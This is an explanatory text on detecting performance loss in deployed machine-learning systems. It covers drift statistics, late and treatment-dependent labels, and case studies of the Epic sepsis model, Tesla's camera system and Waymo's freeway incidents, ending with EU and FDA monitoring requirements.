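A system that passed every test can still lose accuracy later, for example when a hospital buys new scanners or a road crew closes a lane. To notice this, its operators can track the system's inputs, its confidence, its disagreement with other models, or its errors on cases that someone has checked.

### What each signal can miss

| Signal | What it needs | A failure it can miss | A false alarm it can raise |
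|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift test | Inputs | A new diagnostic standard for the same images | More patients of a kind the system handles well |
| Average confidence | The system's outputs | Confident mistakes on images from a new scanner | More cases that look difficult but that the system gets right |
| Disagreement between models | Outputs of several models | Mistakes the models share | Errors in a comparison model that the deployed one doesn't make |
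| Error on labelled cases | Correct answers for recent cases | Anything that happened after the latest labels | Bad luck in a small sample |

Measuring accuracy directly requires labelled cases. Signals that use no labels cannot detect every drop in accuracy, however much data they draw on.

A drift test compares recent inputs with older ones. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts both into the same groups and compares the share $p_i$ of old cases in each group with the share $q_i$ of new ones:

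$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Developers often treat an index above 0.25 as a large shift. In the earlier example of a classifier that was less accurate for older patients, the share of patients under 65 fell from 80% to 50%. The index for that change was 0.42, and accuracy fell from 86% to 80%. If the classifier had been equally accurate for both age groups, the index would still have been 0.42, but accuracy would not have changed.

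*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same drift can have different causes. If the average recorded weight of patients rises, the patients may be heavier, or some clinics may have started entering pounds instead of kilograms. In the second case, an engineer should repair the data feed before retraining the model. The paper's method reproduces both kinds of change on old labelled cases and measures the model's accuracy on them. In experiments with simulated data faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates of current accuracy and of how much a repair would help.

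Disagreement between models is more useful to a developer than a measure of input drift, because it reflects the predictions as well as the inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises drift detectors for raising alarms about harmless shifts and proposes a monitor based on disagreement. The proof that this monitor detects harmful shifts depends on assumptions about how the data change.

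### Why drift tests flag harmless changes in large datasets

A significance test shows whether a difference is likely to be chance, which says little about whether it matters. Suppose a developer compares the average of one input in two samples of $n$ cases each. If the averages differ by $\delta$ standard deviations, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2/n}}$$

and a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Let the average age of patients rise from 50 to 50.2 years, with a standard deviation of 20 years, so that $\delta = 0.01$. With 1,000 patients in each sample, $z$ is 0.22 and there is no alarm. With a million in each, $z$ is 7.1, which is overwhelming evidence of drift, although a difference of ten weeks in average age would hardly affect most models.

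Testing more inputs for changes produces more false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version of a widely used sepsis model has 66 inputs. A hospital that tested each input every week at the 5% significance level would get about three false alarms a week if nothing had changed.

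It is better to decide in advance how large a shift should trigger an alarm. The developer can reweight old labelled cases to imitate a possible shift, find the size of shift at which accuracy drops too far, and set the alarm there.

### Labels that arrive late

Suppose a system reads 200 scans a day with an error rate of 5%, and staff check 20 of them, chosen at random. They count the mistakes in each batch of 200 checked scans and raise an alarm if there are 18 or more. While the error rate stays at 5%, this produces a false alarm about once every two years. If a new scanner doubles the error rate, the next full batch has about a 70% chance of triggering the alarm.

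If staff can check scans on the same day, that batch is complete after ten days, by which time the system has made about 100 extra mistakes. If a diagnosis takes 60 days to confirm, the batch is complete on day 70, after about 700 extra mistakes. Checking more scans per day would shorten the ten days needed to fill the batch, but not the 60-day wait for confirmation.

A small number of labels can go further in combination with a second model that estimates whether each answer is wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses such estimates on unlabelled cases and corrects their bias with labelled ones. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

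$$\widehat{\text{err}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(e_i - g(x_i)\big)$$

where $g(x)$ is the second model's estimate, $N$ is the number of unlabelled cases, $n$ is the number of labelled ones, and $e_i$ is 1 if the system got labelled case $i$ wrong. Suppose the second model estimates an error rate of 12% on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 labelled cases it estimates 11%, but the true rate is 14%. The corrected estimate is $12 + 3 = 15\%$.

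The paper reports that its method gives more accurate and timely monitoring than using labels alone or no labels. Its tests included a language model monitored by another. But if the labels are two months old, the correction is also two months out of date, and a new scanner may have changed the second model's bias since then. Adaptive conformal methods also need recent labels.

### Labels that depend on treatment

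In medicine, doctors who act on a correct warning can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 would become seriously ill. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

| | Ill among 100 flagged | Ill among 900 others | Flagged patients who fall ill | Cases the system flagged |
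|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 40 | 10 | 40% | 80% |
| With treatment | 10 | 10 | 10% | 50% |

The system's predictions are the same in both rows, but a hospital that monitored only the recorded outcomes might conclude that the system had failed and switch it off. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports a simulation in which alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16. This distorted the measured share of cases caught by about 40% and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65%, although the model had not changed.

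They propose estimating what would have happened without the alerts. If $E$ is the change that the alerts cause in the overall share of patients who fall ill, then

$$P(\text{ill without alerts} \mid \text{flagged}) = P(\text{ill} \mid \text{flagged}) - \frac{E}{P(\text{flagged})}$$

In the example, $E$ is $-30/1{,}000 = -0.03$, so the corrected share is $0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 40\%$. $E$ is hard to estimate because researchers must know how well the treatment works and assume that they have measured every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. A hospital could avoid that assumption by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, but this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues note that the illness rate among patients without an alert needs no correction, as long as the system affects treatment only through its alerts.

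Treatment decisions can also make a harmful model look good. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, so doctors withhold a treatment that would have saved them. The deaths then appear to confirm the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that such a model can keep a good AUROC after deployment, so neither a high AUROC nor a falling one is enough to judge whether patients benefit.

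Records may also leave out cases that nobody treated. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. Doctors treat all 60, but only 20 of the other 40. The records then contain 80 cases, and the model appears to have flagged 75% of patients with sepsis when it flagged only 60%.

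### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe, organ-damaging response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.76–0.83. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those flagged had sepsis. Its sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it caught) was 33%, as cited in *External validation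 of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

The Michigan researchers attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis, so it is not evidence that accuracy had drifted. Epic identified cases from billing codes and treated the time a doctor intervened as the onset of sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the illness.

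Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the timing of the scores included affected a model's AUROC in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. With every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also removed scores from after the first sign of treatment. A monitoring report that used all the scores would have made the model look excellent, although it was no better than guessing when a warning could have given doctors new information. Patients' records contained less information at that stage, which may explain part of the fall.

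The warnings also came too late to be of much use in two Houston emergency departments. Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 visits in 2023 and found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within its intended six-hour window. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can train or adjust on their own records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version at a Massachusetts hospital group. Tuttle and colleagues tested the unadjusted version at another group in the same state, and Wong and colleagues tested locally adjusted versions at four health systems. These are their results per hospital visit, with similar definitions of sepsis:

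| Study | Visits | AUROC | Cases caught | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The revised model is clearly better than the original, which it beat at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites. The original's AUROC on the same patients was 0.65–0.84. But the revised model's accuracy still depends on the hospital and on how researchers measure it. In Dutta and colleagues' study, its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, it was 0.86 when they used each patient's maximum score but 0.62 when they evaluated repeated predictions during a stay, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each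 one lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

It is hard to tell from the scores how far to trust them. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. One of the four health systems needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while another needed 37. A hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could therefore miss many more patients than it expected.

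Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, which is a simple form of abstention. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that period, and Wong and colleagues excluded them from the test. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is only about 42% of all cases. The studies do not test whether the system can identify other patients for whom its score is unreliable.

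There is also little public evidence about long-term drift. Dutta and colleagues found no drift, but their test lasted less than six months. They hid the scores from doctors so that the model's alerts could not change the outcomes. A silent test like this is a good starting point for monitoring, but the alerts can affect outcomes once a hospital turns them on. More than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025, according to Epic's figures in Wong and colleagues' study.

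### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system can steer, change lanes and park, but a driver must supervise it. Sun glare, fog or dust can obscure the view of the cameras it relies on. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating crashes in these conditions.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began its Tesla investigation in October 2024 with about 2.4 million cars and four crashes, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) from 新华社 (Xinhua). By July 2026 it covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. The investigation had by then reached engineering analysis, the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pursues a recall. Tesla had until 12 August to answer 24 requests for information or face daily fines.

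In poor visibility, a driver-assistance system may miss an obstacle, which is a loss of accuracy. Separately, it may fail to detect that its cameras are impaired, or warn the driver too late. At 60 mph a car travels 88 feet a second, so a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to take over needs a warning at least 220 feet before the danger. Better cameras or radar might prevent missed obstacles, but an earlier warning could reduce the harm even if the system's vision did not improve.

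NHTSA has asked for material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks may show that Tesla knew about weaknesses in a camera-only system. Tesla announced in 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from two of its models. The agency is also reviewing a 2024 change that turned FSD's warning of degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its sound. A less noticeable warning could leave a driver unaware of a problem that the system had detected correctly.

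We can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, because the reports omit how many miles FSD drove in poor visibility. For the same reason, the rise from four crashes to nine doesn't show that the system became more dangerous. To judge the warnings, outsiders would need to know how often the cameras were impaired, how often the system detected this, and how many seconds drivers then had to react. Federal crash records are of limited help because the published versions contain redactions, a problem raised in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

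### Waymo's cars in construction zones

During the San Francisco power outage, Waymo's driverless cars requested human help more often than its staff could respond. On California freeways, the cars instead repeatedly drove into active construction zones, and one tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after the construction-zone incidents. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the DMV called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety".

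The California DMV's order grounding Waymo's robotaxis on freeways covers both the company's commercial service and its driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

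Waymo's overall safety record is strong. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). It also says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

That record and the DMV's finding are compatible, because an average over all miles can hide a problem in a rare setting. Suppose construction zones account for one mile in 1,000, and Waymo's injury-crash rate there is ten times its rate elsewhere. Its overall advantage over human drivers would shrink only from 82% to 81.8%. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't affect the figure, even if it came close to a road worker. Counting wrong entries per 1,000 construction zones passed would be better for monitoring, since a developer can learn from them before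 anyone gets hurt.

Driving into a closed lane shows that the system misjudged where it could go, but the news reports do not show whether it also failed to recognise that the scene was unusual. The system might have assigned high confidence to the lane being open, or it might have detected a conflict between its map and the cones but continued anyway. The first case would call for better recognition of construction zones, and the second for a stricter rule about when to stop or ask for help. The reports also omit how many construction zones the cars passed safely, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

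### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and their instructions must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data after sale. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

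US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance lets medical device makers describe planned changes to a model in advance, along with how they will test the changes. Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds that the FDA and European authorities stress continuous monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance.

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance has a general requirement that developers provide uncertainty estimates and test them under distribution shift. The FDA's guidance is advisory, though the agency can ask for more evidence about a particular device. A developer can therefore report good average accuracy without showing that the system's confidence falls when its accuracy does.

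Monitoring is also uncommon. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that hospitals rarely have funding for it.

Even a written monitoring plan can miss a serious failure. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan for quarterly reviews of calibration and subgroup AUROC. Under this plan, the hospital must revalidate the model if AUROC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence shifts by more than 10%. The original Epic model would have passed that AUROC limit with Kamran and colleagues' figure of 0.87 but failed with their figure of 0.47. A useful plan also has to specify which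 predictions count, how staff will identify cases that nobody treated, and how long the correct answers take to arrive.
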